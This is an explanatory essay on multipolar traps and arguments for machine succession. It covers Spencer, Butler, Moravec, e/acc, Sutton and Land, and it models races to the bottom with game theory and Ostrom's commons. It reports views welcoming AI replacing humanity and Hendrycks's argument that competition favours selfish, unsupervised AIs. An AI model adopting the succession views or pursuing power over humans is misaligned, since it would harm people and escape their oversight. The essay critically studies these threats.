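# Multipolar traps and races to the bottom: the argument that competition among AIs would destroy value

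## Selection, progress and the case for machine succession

In a multipolar trap, each of many competitors gains by sacrificing something they all value, so they all sacrifice it and none ends up ahead. The familiar case is a race to the bottom, in which rivals keep lowering a standard, such as safety or wages, because whoever keeps it high loses. Over the past two decades, a number of writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a world of many competing AIs could be such a trap on the largest possible scale. Competition among AIs could remove love, leisure or even consciousness if these turn out not to help an AI win.

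The opposite view, that competition produces good things, is much older. The argument for machine succession is that competition produced eyes and brains, and later railways and cheap food, so if machines now outcompete people, machines are the next good thing. People who hope for this and people who fear it often make the same forecast. They disagree about whether what wins a competition tends to be good, which can be at least partly investigated.

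### Selection, fitness and value

Selection is the process by which variants that survive, spread or expand more than others come to make up more of a population. The usual test for it comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, quote his 1970 version, which has three conditions: individuals in a population differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations, so that fitness is heritable. In 1985 Lewontin restated the conditions more abstractly as variation, differential fitness and heredity, which are each necessary and together sufficient for selection.

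None of the listed conditions requires genes, or even life. Darwin applied the idea to languages, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes selection as an algorithm that runs on any material meeting the conditions. Firms, religions and computer programs can therefore undergo selection too. How well AIs meet the conditions is disputed and needs its own section.

Fitness here means how well a variant survives, spreads copies of itself or expands in a given environment, not how good it is. Value is what is worth having for its own sake. Common candidates are consciousness, pleasure, love, beauty and leisure, though people dispute the list.

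A little algebra keeps the two apart. Suppose variant $i$ has share $p_i$ of a population and grows at a fixed rate $w_i$, while the average growth rate is $\bar{w}$. Its share changes at the rate $p_i(w_i-\bar{w})$, so it gains ground if it grows faster than average and loses ground otherwise. Weight those changes by $w_i$, add them up, and average fitness turns out to rise at a rate equal to the variance in fitness:

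$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt}=\sum_i p_i w_i(w_i-\bar{w})=\mathrm{Var}(w)$$

This is a stripped-down version of what the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Now give each variant a second number, $v_i$, for how much it contains of whatever is worth having. The same steps yield

$$\frac{d\bar{v}}{dt}=\mathrm{Cov}(v,w)$$

which is a simple case of an equation that George Price, another geneticist, published in 1970. A variance is never negative, so in this model selection cannot lower average fitness. A covariance can have either sign. If the better variants are also the fitter ones, average value rises, and if value costs fitness, it falls.

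The model is crude, since it assumes fixed growth rates and perfect copying, and nobody knows how to measure value on a single scale. But it helps identify the point of disagreement. Natural progress is the claim that selection left alone tends to produce better things, not only fitter ones. In the model's terms, that means this covariance is usually positive.

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Some successionists mean only that people should stop steering the future, while others mean that the future need not contain people at all. Several people have argued for one of these positions by appealing to natural progress.

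### Evolution with a direction

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", argued in "Progress: Its Law and Cause" (1857) that stars, embryos and societies all follow one law of development, from uniformity to a variety of specialised parts. He had already written in *Social Statics* (1851) that progress was a necessity, not an accident.

The most careful version of the argument has three premises. First, over the long run evolution has produced more complex and capable beings. Second, it did so because ability helps in competition, which is still true. Third, people cite complexity and ability when they rank a human life above a bacterium's. The conclusion is that whatever outcompetes humanity by the same process will probably rank above us as we rank above our ancestors, and that anyone who is glad earlier apes did not halt the process has no obvious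 reason to halt it now.

Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, extended these ideas to machines four years after *On the Origin of Species*. His letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, on 13 June 1863. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the period's ideas about self-reproducing machines, Butler began by observing that machinery had developed far faster than animals or plants ever had, and asked where this would end. He treated devices as species. In the text reprinted in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, he imagines that watches might one day replace clocks entirely, leaving clocks as extinct as the early saurians. He concluded that people were creating their own successors.

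Butler also predicted that the successors would be morally better than us, free of jealousy, avarice and shame, and superior in self-control. It is worth noticing that his own mechanism gives no reason to expect this. If the watch beats the clock, it does so because buyers prefer something they can carry, and freedom from envy plays no part. (Nor did Butler end with a welcome. The letter closes with a call for war to the death against the machines, and how much of it he meant as a joke is hard to tell.)

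Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the forecast its modern form in *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first replicators were clay crystals and that organic molecules began as useful additions to the clay before displacing it. Moravec thought culture was about to displace DNA in the same way. He expected machines, which had started as additions to human life, to soon carry everything that humans carry, only faster. He regarded them as humanity's children, and parents do not usually think it tragic for their children to outlive them.

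Boudry and Friederich remark that many early predictions about machines relied on an outdated picture of selection as a force driving life towards perfection, with machines as the inevitable next step. Lewontin's conditions for selection include no such force. Tapeworms descend from animals with guts and blind cavefish from fish with working eyes, and in both cases selection plausibly favoured the loss or at least did not prevent it.

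The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould went further in *Full House* (1996). He argued that life began near the minimum possible complexity, so even aimless change could spread only toward greater complexity. The most complex organism would become more complex over time, while the typical organism remained a bacterium. If Gould is right, the first premise holds because the trend is real, but the second fails because nothing drives it. Biologists have not settled this, and arms races between predators and prey do seem to improve some abilities. But those arms races select for teeth and speed as readily as for anything a philosopher would consider valuable.

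### A good record

One can defend natural progress by its results, without assuming any law of history. Selection, without foresight, produced every mind we know of and every capacity for pleasure and affection. Market competition is a kind of selection among firms and techniques, and over the two centuries in which it spread, world income per person rose more than tenfold. Central planners have tried to do better and have mostly done worse. So competition deserves the benefit of the doubt, including when it starts to favour machines.

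The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen takes a strongly favourable view of markets. Mother Jones quotes his claim that "technological innovation in a market system is inherently philanthropic". He often cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in the United States capture only about two per cent of the value their innovations create, while the rest goes to everyone else.

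The argument depends largely on comparing competition with planning. Its defenders can admit that competition produces waste and cruelty, because they need only argue that nothing else has found good things as reliably, and that anyone who proposes to stop it claims to know in advance what is worth finding.

Reading the evolutionary record as a story of progress is selective. Selection also produced malaria, and wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive, which Darwin could not reconcile with a benevolent creator. The people reading the record are also among the successes it contains. Any beings able to ask whether evolution tends to produce minds will find that their own history did, whether minds were likely or a fluke, so our history is weaker evidence of such a tendency than it seems.

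The third point seems the most serious. Markets produced good results when firms got rich by selling things to people, hiring people and obeying laws that people made. A firm with human customers has to please at least some humans to succeed. Those results are little guide to competition in which the buyers, the workers and perhaps the owners are AIs.

### What the universe favours

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), which began online in 2022, bases the case for machine succession on physics. Its founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Based Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) sets out the argument, which moves in steps from thermodynamics to capitalism.

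The argument starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, in which matter driven by an outside source of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. The notes conclude that futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy are exponentially more likely. On this account, life is matter that has become good at this, and replication makes more of it. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it lets an organism find patterns that lead to resources. Firms and states are larger organisms made of many agents, and capitalism moves resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. The notes therefore recommend following what they call the "will of the universe", speeding the process up, and feeling no special loyalty to biology, because intelligence will need other materials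 to spread to the stars.

This view has two supporting arguments. The first is Spencer's appeal to consistency: if every species in our ancestry had feared its own offshoots, civilisation would never have arisen. The second is a case for open competition based on Fisher's theorem: because average fitness rises in proportion to variance, a society that suppresses variety through top-down control slows its own adaptation, and regulators also work from models far too simple for the system they are trying to steer.

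The physics supports less than this. The relation behind England's work, due to Gavin Crooks, compares a process with its own reversal. In simplified form,

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})}=e^{\Delta S/k}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the entropy the process produces and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A process that makes a lot of entropy is therefore exponentially unlikely to run backwards. Which of two different forward processes will happen, and how fast, also depends on energy barriers and starting points. Coal lying in air could release a great deal of free energy and may still lie there for centuries. There is also a question of what the favoured thing is supposed to be. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy far faster than the forest did, and nobody in the movement prefers the fire.

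The derivation above shows that Fisher's theorem gives a result about fitness. To reach a conclusion about value, an e/acc writer needs the other equation and a reason to think the covariance is positive. The notes offer one such reason. They claim that we need not worry about "zombie" intelligences (capable systems with no inner experience), because these would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. If true, this would matter enormously, since competition would then protect consciousness, which most people think every other value depends on. But the support for the claim is weak. The notes posit that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes some threshold of scale, and they do not explain what an unconscious system of equal ability would be worse at.

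### Sutton, and the debate in 2025 and 2026

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made a more compact case in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He thinks these four premises together make succession to AIs, or to people augmented by AI, inevitable.

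Sutton says this forecast leaves room for both good and bad outcomes. He welcomes it for a separate reason. He sees four great stages of the universe, in which dust becomes stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make more of themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds can be understood and so changed deliberately, and they may design others. Sutton thinks humanity should be proud of starting this. He says it is up to us whether to count the new minds as our offspring or as strangers.

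Patel accepted all four steps but did not share Sutton's optimism about succession. He argued that future Nazis would be human too, and that this would be no reason to give them power. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, he said, and someone living under the tsar would have wanted to know which kind was coming before supporting it. Patel proposed treating AIs as people treat their children, trying to make them honest and decent without dictating their careers. Sutton answered that people disagree about values, that humanity's own record is poor, and that arriving first does not entitle a species to control everything that follows. He did agree that change should be voluntary.

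The fourth step, that the most intelligent gain power, is a claim about fitness, and such claims don't establish what the winners will be like. The hopeful part of Sutton's story depends on design. If people really understand and choose what they build, blind selection has less influence on the outcome, and Boudry and Friederich would largely agree with him on this. Patel worried that the entities now arriving are ones "we don't fully understand", and if he is right, the age of design has not quite started.

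Sutton's position has not softened since. In *The future of AI*, a talk given on 10 February 2026, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, something to embrace with courage and pride. Sutton also argued for decentralised cooperation and against centralised control based on fear.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that advise the US government. One researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that he would find human extinction acceptable because AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

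Vox treats this as the spread of an attitude that has existed in the industry for some time. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to keep digital minds from taking over. Andreessen has listed e/acc writers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put the label in his social media profile. It is less clear than the article suggests how many of these people want humanity replaced. Many who use the e/acc label probably mean that they favor building technology quickly, so having it in a profile is weak evidence that someone wants that.

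The symposium's organiser, Daniel Faggella, bases his case on value and hardly relies on selection. He told his audience that consciousness may be the rarest thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it like a torch. If AIs could carry it further and have experiences better than any of ours, he argued, people should let them. Many critics reject this outright. Pope Leo, in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, urges people to remain "profoundly human", while the philosopher Shannon Vallor regards a humanism built on fixed human traits as naive. Even if Faggella is right, his argument supports handing over to a worthy AI, and it doesn't support handing over to whichever AI wins the competition unless there is some reason to expect the winner to be worthy.

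### Favoured and good

A reader answered the e/acc notes in a comment with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, explaining that the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. The story is an everyday version of the objection that philosophers have raised against evolutionary ethics since the nineteenth century.

T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most energetic public defender, argued in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics" that evolution might explain how people came to have a moral sense, but not which of their impulses they should obey. He complained that "fittest" had come to suggest "best", when it only means best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic algae that turn snow red. And since the same process produced both our kind and our cruel impulses, the thief follows nature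 as much as the philanthropist does. Huxley concluded that ethical progress means fighting the "cosmic process" of evolution. In an introduction he added the next year, he compared civilisation to a garden, which lasts only as long as somebody keeps weeding it.

G. E. Moore supplied the logical argument ten years later in *Principia Ethica*, with Spencer as one of his main targets. It makes sense to ask whether something more evolved is good. If "good" meant "more evolved", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. The same argument applies to any other natural description proposed as the meaning of "good". Moore called the attempt to define goodness in this way the naturalistic fallacy.

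Philosophers have since found limits to this argument. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance, so an open question about words does not prove that two properties are distinct. A successionist can also avoid the fallacy by stating the missing premise openly, for example that growth in intelligence is what ultimately matters. This is legitimate, but the premise then needs an ethical defence, which biology and physics will not provide.

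Nick Land thinks the whole objection rests on an illusion. Land is a British philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s and later became a central figure on the anti-democratic right. According to Prospect, he set out to debunk the idea that all people share in a common humanity from which universal laws and rights follow. His argument about machines is the most radical in this literature, because it denies that there is anywhere to stand from which to judge selection. It can be laid out like this:

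1. Every value that anyone holds began as a means to survival or growth.
2. There is no source of purposes outside nature.
3. So whoever condemns selection does it with a standard that selection made.
4. An intelligence that keeps improving itself will outcompete one that ties itself to any other goal.
5. So the growth of intelligence is the only purpose that lasts, and objections on behalf of human values are expressions of fear.

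Land uses this argument against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Supporters of the thesis accept that nearly every goal makes certain sub-goals useful, including self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. Land replies that these are the only real goals. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), quotes Land's key sentence: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." On this account, love of one's children began as a means of spreading genes and grew into something people value for its own sake.

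Elsewhere, Land imagines that Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thinks that refusing the pill means trusting something more than intelligence as a guide to what is right, which he considers self-defeating. But Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a safer pill or first thinking about which changes to his values would count as losing them.

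In the essay "Hell-Baked", Land argues that everything people cherish came from an immense and pitiless culling, and that whatever escapes it degenerates. Unlike Spencer, who expected selection to end in happiness, Land expects the culling to continue.

Pollack accepts that the sentence about hypertrophy may be true, and he regards the ban on looking for purposes outside nature as a statement of faith. He then points out that if nature contains no higher purpose, it contains no instruction to maximise intelligence either, so people are free to prefer human happiness. This seems right, because the origin of a standard does not settle what it can be used for. Our ability to count presumably evolved because it was useful, but we can still use it to find mistakes in an evolved creature's sums. Similarly, learning why natural selection made her love her daughter gives a mother no reason to stop.

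The philosopher Reza Negarestani makes a later, angrier attack in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). His own work does not defend ordinary humanism, but he argues that positions like Land's are built to be immune to reasons. The charge is understandable, because if whatever wins was right to win, no possible outcome could count against the theory.

What survives all this is step 4, and step 4 is a prediction. Land can concede that people are free to prefer love or leisure and add that those who act on the preference will lose. Here he agrees with many of the people most alarmed by AI. (Scott Alexander, who accepts much of Land's description, replied in 2014 that the thing to do is to end the competition, not to join it.)

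### The argument in four premises

Huxley and Moore show that "selection favours it" does not entail "it is good". That leaves open the possibility that selection favours good things anyway, as a matter of fact, and a believer in natural progress could accept every word of Moore and remain cheerful. The objection that matters more for AI is empirical. It takes the believer's own method, which is to look at what selection does, and reaches the opposite result:

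1. Many AIs will compete, and people or the AIs themselves will copy the winners.
2. Some of the things people value cost fitness.
3. Those who pay that cost lose, and competition does not bring the lost things back.
4. Nothing restrains the process.

So little of value is left.

Lewontin's conditions bear on the first premise. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development satisfies all three and will therefore favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich are not convinced by his argument as it stands, because people with foresight do much of the selecting. They agree, however, that AIs would be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

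The second premise is hard to deny as written, since it requires only that one or two values be a disadvantage in competition. But losing some values doesn't by itself imply that *little* of value would be left, which is the conclusion. That depends largely on which values are lost. A world that had lost only leisure would be worse but still worth something. On most views, a world without consciousness would contain nothing that could be good for anyone, so the e/acc claim about zombies needs a better argument than it has received.

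The third premise is that small costs add up. Suppose two kinds of AI-run firm start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends a little on something its makers care about but nobody pays for, and grows by 9 per cent. After a century the second kind has about 29 per cent of their combined size, and after five centuries about 1 per cent. But it also grows several thousandfold in the first century, so its shrinking share becomes a loss only when land, energy or raw materials run short and one firm can't expand except at another's expense. The premise also holds that what is lost stays lost. Defenders of competition have a serious reply to this, which is that competition breeds cooperation and might rebuild much of what it destroys.

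The fourth premise resembles the first step of Sutton's argument, that nobody is in charge. Sutton takes this as a fact about the world and, on the whole, a healthy one, while to Huxley's gardener it is a job someone has neglected. The premise can hold even if restraint is possible, as long as restraint never comes or comes only after the systems that would have accepted it have lost.

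## What a multipolar trap is

A competition can go unrestrained even when everyone in it dislikes where it is heading. In the mid-twentieth century, game theorists worked out how this can happen, and the simplest case needs only two players.

### Two prisoners

A prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker made up this story for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had already studied the game behind it at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

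Call silence cooperation and confession defection. Let $R$ be what each player gets if both cooperate, and $P$ what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever

$$T>R>P>S$$

Confessing is better for a robber if the other stays silent, because $T>R$, and also if the other confesses, because $P>S$. Confession therefore dominates silence, meaning it is better whatever the other robber does. If both robbers act on this reasoning, they get $P$ each, when they could have had $R$ each by staying silent.

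A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. An outcome is Pareto-inferior if some other available outcome is better for at least one player and worse for nobody. Mutual confession is Pareto-inferior because both robbers would prefer mutual silence. Competition is a negative-sum dynamic when it leads to an outcome that is worse for every participant than some available alternative.

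The players don't have to be selfish to be in this position. They only have to rank the outcomes in this order, for whatever reason, so two charities competing for the same donors could be in it too. The structure also doesn't make the bad outcome inevitable. The encyclopedia describes Bill, who has a blue cap and would like a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would like a blue one. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, but both would be better off swapping than keeping what they have. Most trade has this structure, and people still trade because courts and reputations deter them from taking the other person's cap without handing over their own.

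### A thousand fish farms

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander supplied a well-known version with many players in Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a critique of free-market politics that he had written about five years before reposting it. (He said by then that it no longer completely reflected his views.)

A thousand identical fish farms share a lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. With a thousand farms polluting, nobody makes any money. A filter that removes all of a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If $k$ farms have no filter, a farm with a filter earns $700-k$ dollars and a farm without one earns $1000-k$.

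| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without one | Profit of the whole lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Suppose everyone starts with a filter. A farmer called Steve disconnects his and earns $999, while the others earn $699. They start to copy him, and once 400 farms have disconnected, Steve earns $600, which is less than he earned when everyone filtered. But he still has no reason to reconnect, since the filter would cost him $300 and bring him $1.

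Further down the table, once more than 700 farms have disconnected their filters, a farm with a filter loses money while a farm without one still makes a profit. Alexander doesn't mention this. A farmer who filters on principle will eventually go bankrupt, and whoever buys the site is unlikely to share the principle. So selection among the farms, like the farmers' own choices, reduces the number of filters.

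The general condition is simple. Suppose there are $n$ competitors, restraint costs the one who practises it $c$, and each act of restraint benefits every competitor, including that one, by $b$. There is a trap when

$$b<c<nb$$

The left side means that any one competitor loses by restraining itself, and the right side means that the group would gain from restraint. In the lake example, the three numbers are 1, 300 and 1,000. Each farm that disconnects its filter saves $300 and destroys $1,000 of profit across the lake. If only the farms' profits count, there would be no trap with 200 farms, because the filters would cost more than the pollution.

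The word "multipolar" fits because the number of owners matters as well as the number of farms. A company that owns $m$ of the farms gains $m$ dollars from each filter it runs, so it will filter without any agreement if it owns more than 300. The lake would stay clean if three companies of equal size owned all the farms, but not if four did.

The sacrifice can also be time. In *Moloch*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Ruby and Ravid give the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with each other. They all lose research time, and none of them ends up with more money. Ruby and Ravid call this a "bad Nash equilibrium" and take their title from an essay in which Alexander collects many such cases.

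In Alexander's story, every farmer signs a Filter Pact except Mike, who then earns $999, and the pact falls apart as others imitate him. Alexander concludes that the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter. A fine of $300 a month would be enough, since a farm gains only $299 by disconnecting its filter. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because the waste drifts.

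The pact is weaker than it needs to be, though, because it binds the people who signed it even if Mike stays out. If it took effect only once all thousand farms had signed, Mike's refusal would leave him with nothing, and signing would be the sensible choice. He might still refuse, betting that the other 999 would drop the condition. Somebody would also have to enforce the pact, which is a large part of the king's job.

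### Similar problems

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the tragedy of the commons famous in a 1968 article in *Science*. Herdsmen share a pasture, and each gets all the income from an extra cow but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass. The lake also combines private gains with shared damage, but there the gain from going without a filter is always $299, and every extra filter helps the group. On the pasture, adding a cow is more tempting when the others hold back and the grass is good, and the herdsmen as a group do best with some grazing. The pasture therefore needs a quota, which someone has to work out. The lake needs only a ban on going without a filter.

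A single cheat can do much more harm in an arms race than among the farms. A lone farm without a filter costs each of the others $1 a month, but a state that stays armed after all the others disarm may conquer them, leaving them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a player who can do this a foul-dealer. Partial cooperation is worth little in such a game, and each side needs to be nearly certain that the others will cooperate before it gives anything up.

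A reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil questions whether states behave this way, since Canada and Mexico don't try to match the United States army and some countries have no army at all. This is a good point about neighbours who don't expect to fight, but it applies less to rivals who do, and world military spending has risen for most of the past decade.

The stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, is a problem of trust. Two hunters can work together to catch a stag, which is worth 4 to each of them, or either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3. Someone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Neither hunter wants to cheat, because each prefers the stag if the other will help. Hunting stags together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria, and the hunters may settle for hares because each doubts the other. With these numbers, the stag is worth trying for only if the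 chance of help is above 75 per cent. If catching it took ten hunters, each would have to be nearly 97 per cent reliable to make it worth trying. A believable promise solves a stag hunt but not the lake problem, because Mike profits most by breaking the pact when everyone else keeps it.

In a Malthusian trap, population grows until food is so short that deaths equal births, and most people live at the edge of subsistence. As on the lake, everyone is worse off and no family can fix this alone. Alexander counts the Malthusian trap as one of his cases, but the blog Nintil objects that the number of players is growing and that nobody has to give up anything they value to beat a rival. Nintil adds that rich countries escaped after the Industrial Revolution without anyone planning it, and that their birth rates have since fallen below two children per woman.

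### When the trap opens

Nintil's main reply is that people are not completely selfish, and that making them even 5 per cent less selfish would be enough to escape many traps. Suppose a farmer on the lake values a dollar of anyone else's profit at a fraction $a$ of a dollar of his own. The filter is then worth $1+999a$ dollars a month to him, which exceeds $300 only if $a$ is above about 0.30. At 5 per cent it is worth about $51, which would be enough if filters cost $50 a month, but not at $300.

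Nintil's stronger point is that most real dilemmas recur. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, the players did not always defect. John Nash pointed out that this showed nothing about a game that people play only once, because players who will meet again can reward and punish each other.

Suppose every farm filters as long as all the others have done so, and after any defection they all stop filtering permanently. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be what a dollar next month is worth today. A farm that keeps filtering earns $700 every month. A farm that disconnects earns $999 once and nothing afterwards. Filtering is at least as good if

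$$\frac{700}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 999,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ \frac{299}{999}\approx 0.30$$

In the general notation, the threshold is $(T-R)/(T-P)$. A farm in this example would fall below it only if it valued a dollar next month at less than 30 cents today, or thought it would probably be out of business by then. So ordinary impatience can't explain why a lake like this would stay dirty.

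The calculation shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. If everyone knows which month is the last, no threat works in that month, so none works in the month before, and so on back to the first. In theory, then, nobody ever cooperates, though people in experiments tend to cooperate until near the end. And if nobody filters, no farm gains by starting, so permanent pollution remains an equilibrium however patient the farms are. Repetition turns the lake into something like a stag hunt, in which a farm does better by filtering if it trusts the others to filter too. Players also may not know how patient the others are, a case Maor and Solan (2014) study in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*.

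Trust seems to get much harder as groups grow. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) reports laboratory experiments with repeated dilemmas. When cooperating cost $9, 50.3 per cent of first moves were cooperative in pairs, but only 3.5 per cent in groups of four. When it cost $1, the rate was 79.2 per cent in groups of four and 35.7 per cent in groups of ten. A plausible reason is that each additional player is another person who might not cooperate. If each of the other players independently has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them will is 73 per cent with three others and 39 per cent with nine. In the experiments, a measure that assumes this independence predicted well which groups went on cooperating, but was not enough to predict their first moves.

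### A thousand players who cannot see each other

The threshold of 0.30 also assumes that everyone notices a defection immediately. Suppose instead that the others notice a disconnected filter with probability $d$ each month. A cheat then keeps earning $999 until somebody catches him, and the condition becomes

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{299}{299+700d}$$

If $d$ is 1, this is the old threshold. If $d$ is 10 per cent, the discount factor has to be at least 0.81, and if $d$ is 0.1 per cent, at least 0.998. A discount factor of 0.998 corresponds to an interest rate of less than 3 per cent a year, and few businesses are that patient.

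On a lake with a thousand farms, $d$ could easily be that low. A farmer who can see only his own fish and accounts has to detect a change of $1 a month, and a week of warm weather might change his profits more than that.

Grim trigger also works badly in a large group. If each filter has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down in any month, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one on the lake will break down that month, and the strategy would then end the pact. The threat of punishment is also hard to believe. To punish Mike, who costs each of them $1, the other 999 farmers would each give up about $700 a month, and Mike can guess that they would rather put up with him.

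*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) gives a general result of this kind. Folk theorems show that patient players can sustain almost any level of cooperation in repeated games. The 2014 paper proves that this fails in large games where players see only a noisy public signal and each player's effect on it becomes negligible. Essentially the only equilibria left are those of the game played once, so in the lake example no one uses a filter.

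Farms could publish their records as a remedy, but whether this works depends on who controls the records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) finds that when players meet random partners and choose which past signals to show them, sufficiently long-lived players almost never cooperate. This is probably because a player with a long history has plenty of good signals to show and can leave out the bad ones.

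Some results for strangers are more hopeful. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) notes that Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed in the 1990s that "contagious" equilibria can exist in large finite populations, though not in infinite ones. In these equilibria, anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, so cheating spreads until it reaches the person who began it. Fear of starting this can keep everyone honest, but someone could also start it by mistake.

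### Commons that lasted

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people who share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals behave. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), describes experiments in which letting people talk reduced overharvesting and increased their joint earnings, even though standard theory predicts that talk alone won't help. It also describes large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world, which challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them.

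Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* contains many examples. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 said that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishermen drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the best places, and whoever had a good spot that day had every reason to turn up and chase off intruders. Comparing commons that had lasted for generations, Ostrom found eight features that most of them shared:

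1. People know who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of those who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check on the resource and its users, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
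7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
8. In large systems, local groups form part of wider ones.

Several of these address weaknesses in the thousand farms' pact. Monitoring raises $d$. Small first penalties keep a broken filter from ending the pact, and they are easy enough to impose that a cheat can expect to face them. Boundaries keep out newcomers who never agreed to the pact.

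Alexander considers the objection that the fish farmers would keep a pact voluntarily and answers, "Empirically, no." As a general claim about shared resources, this is too strong. His main example is the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland, which he blames on fishermen who would not hold back and on resistance to regulation. But Canada set quotas from the 1970s on, and they were too high partly because government scientists had overestimated the number of fish. The collapse therefore resulted from bad estimates as well as a failure to coordinate.

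Ostrom's evidence has limits too. Commons that lasted for centuries are easier to find than those that failed early, although she did study failures. She also restricted her book to fairly small cases, in which 50 to 15,000 people depended on the resource. Many were neighbours who expected their grandchildren to live there too. Excluding newcomers, or even knowing who the competitors are, is much harder when anyone in the world can join.

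### Progress that everyone rejects

Fisher's theorem rules out a fall in average fitness only when each variant grows at a fixed rate. On the lake, a farm's success depends on what the others do. Suppose that each kind of farm multiplies at a rate equal to its profit, and let $x$ be the share of farms without filters. Average profit is $700(1-x)$, and $x$ grows at the rate $300x(1-x)$, so

$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt}=\underbrace{90{,}000\,x(1-x)}_{\text{variance in fitness}}-\underbrace{300{,}000\,x(1-x)}_{\text{dirtier water}}=-210{,}000\,x(1-x)$$

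The first term is Fisher's, and it is positive as usual. But the winners make the water worse for everyone as they spread, and this effect is more than three times as large. Selection favours the fitter farms at every moment, and average fitness falls to zero. (Fisher knew about this possibility, and wrote of the deterioration of the environment as something that works against his theorem.)

An outcome that is bad for all the competitors may be good for other people. The public is better off when both bank robbers confess. Shopkeepers would all earn more if none of them cut prices, but governments forbid them to agree on this because customers benefit from the competition. Nintil defends some cartels as a form of cooperation, but whether a cartel is good depends on how it affects people outside it. With competition among AIs, it likewise matters whether anyone outside the competition still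 gains from it.

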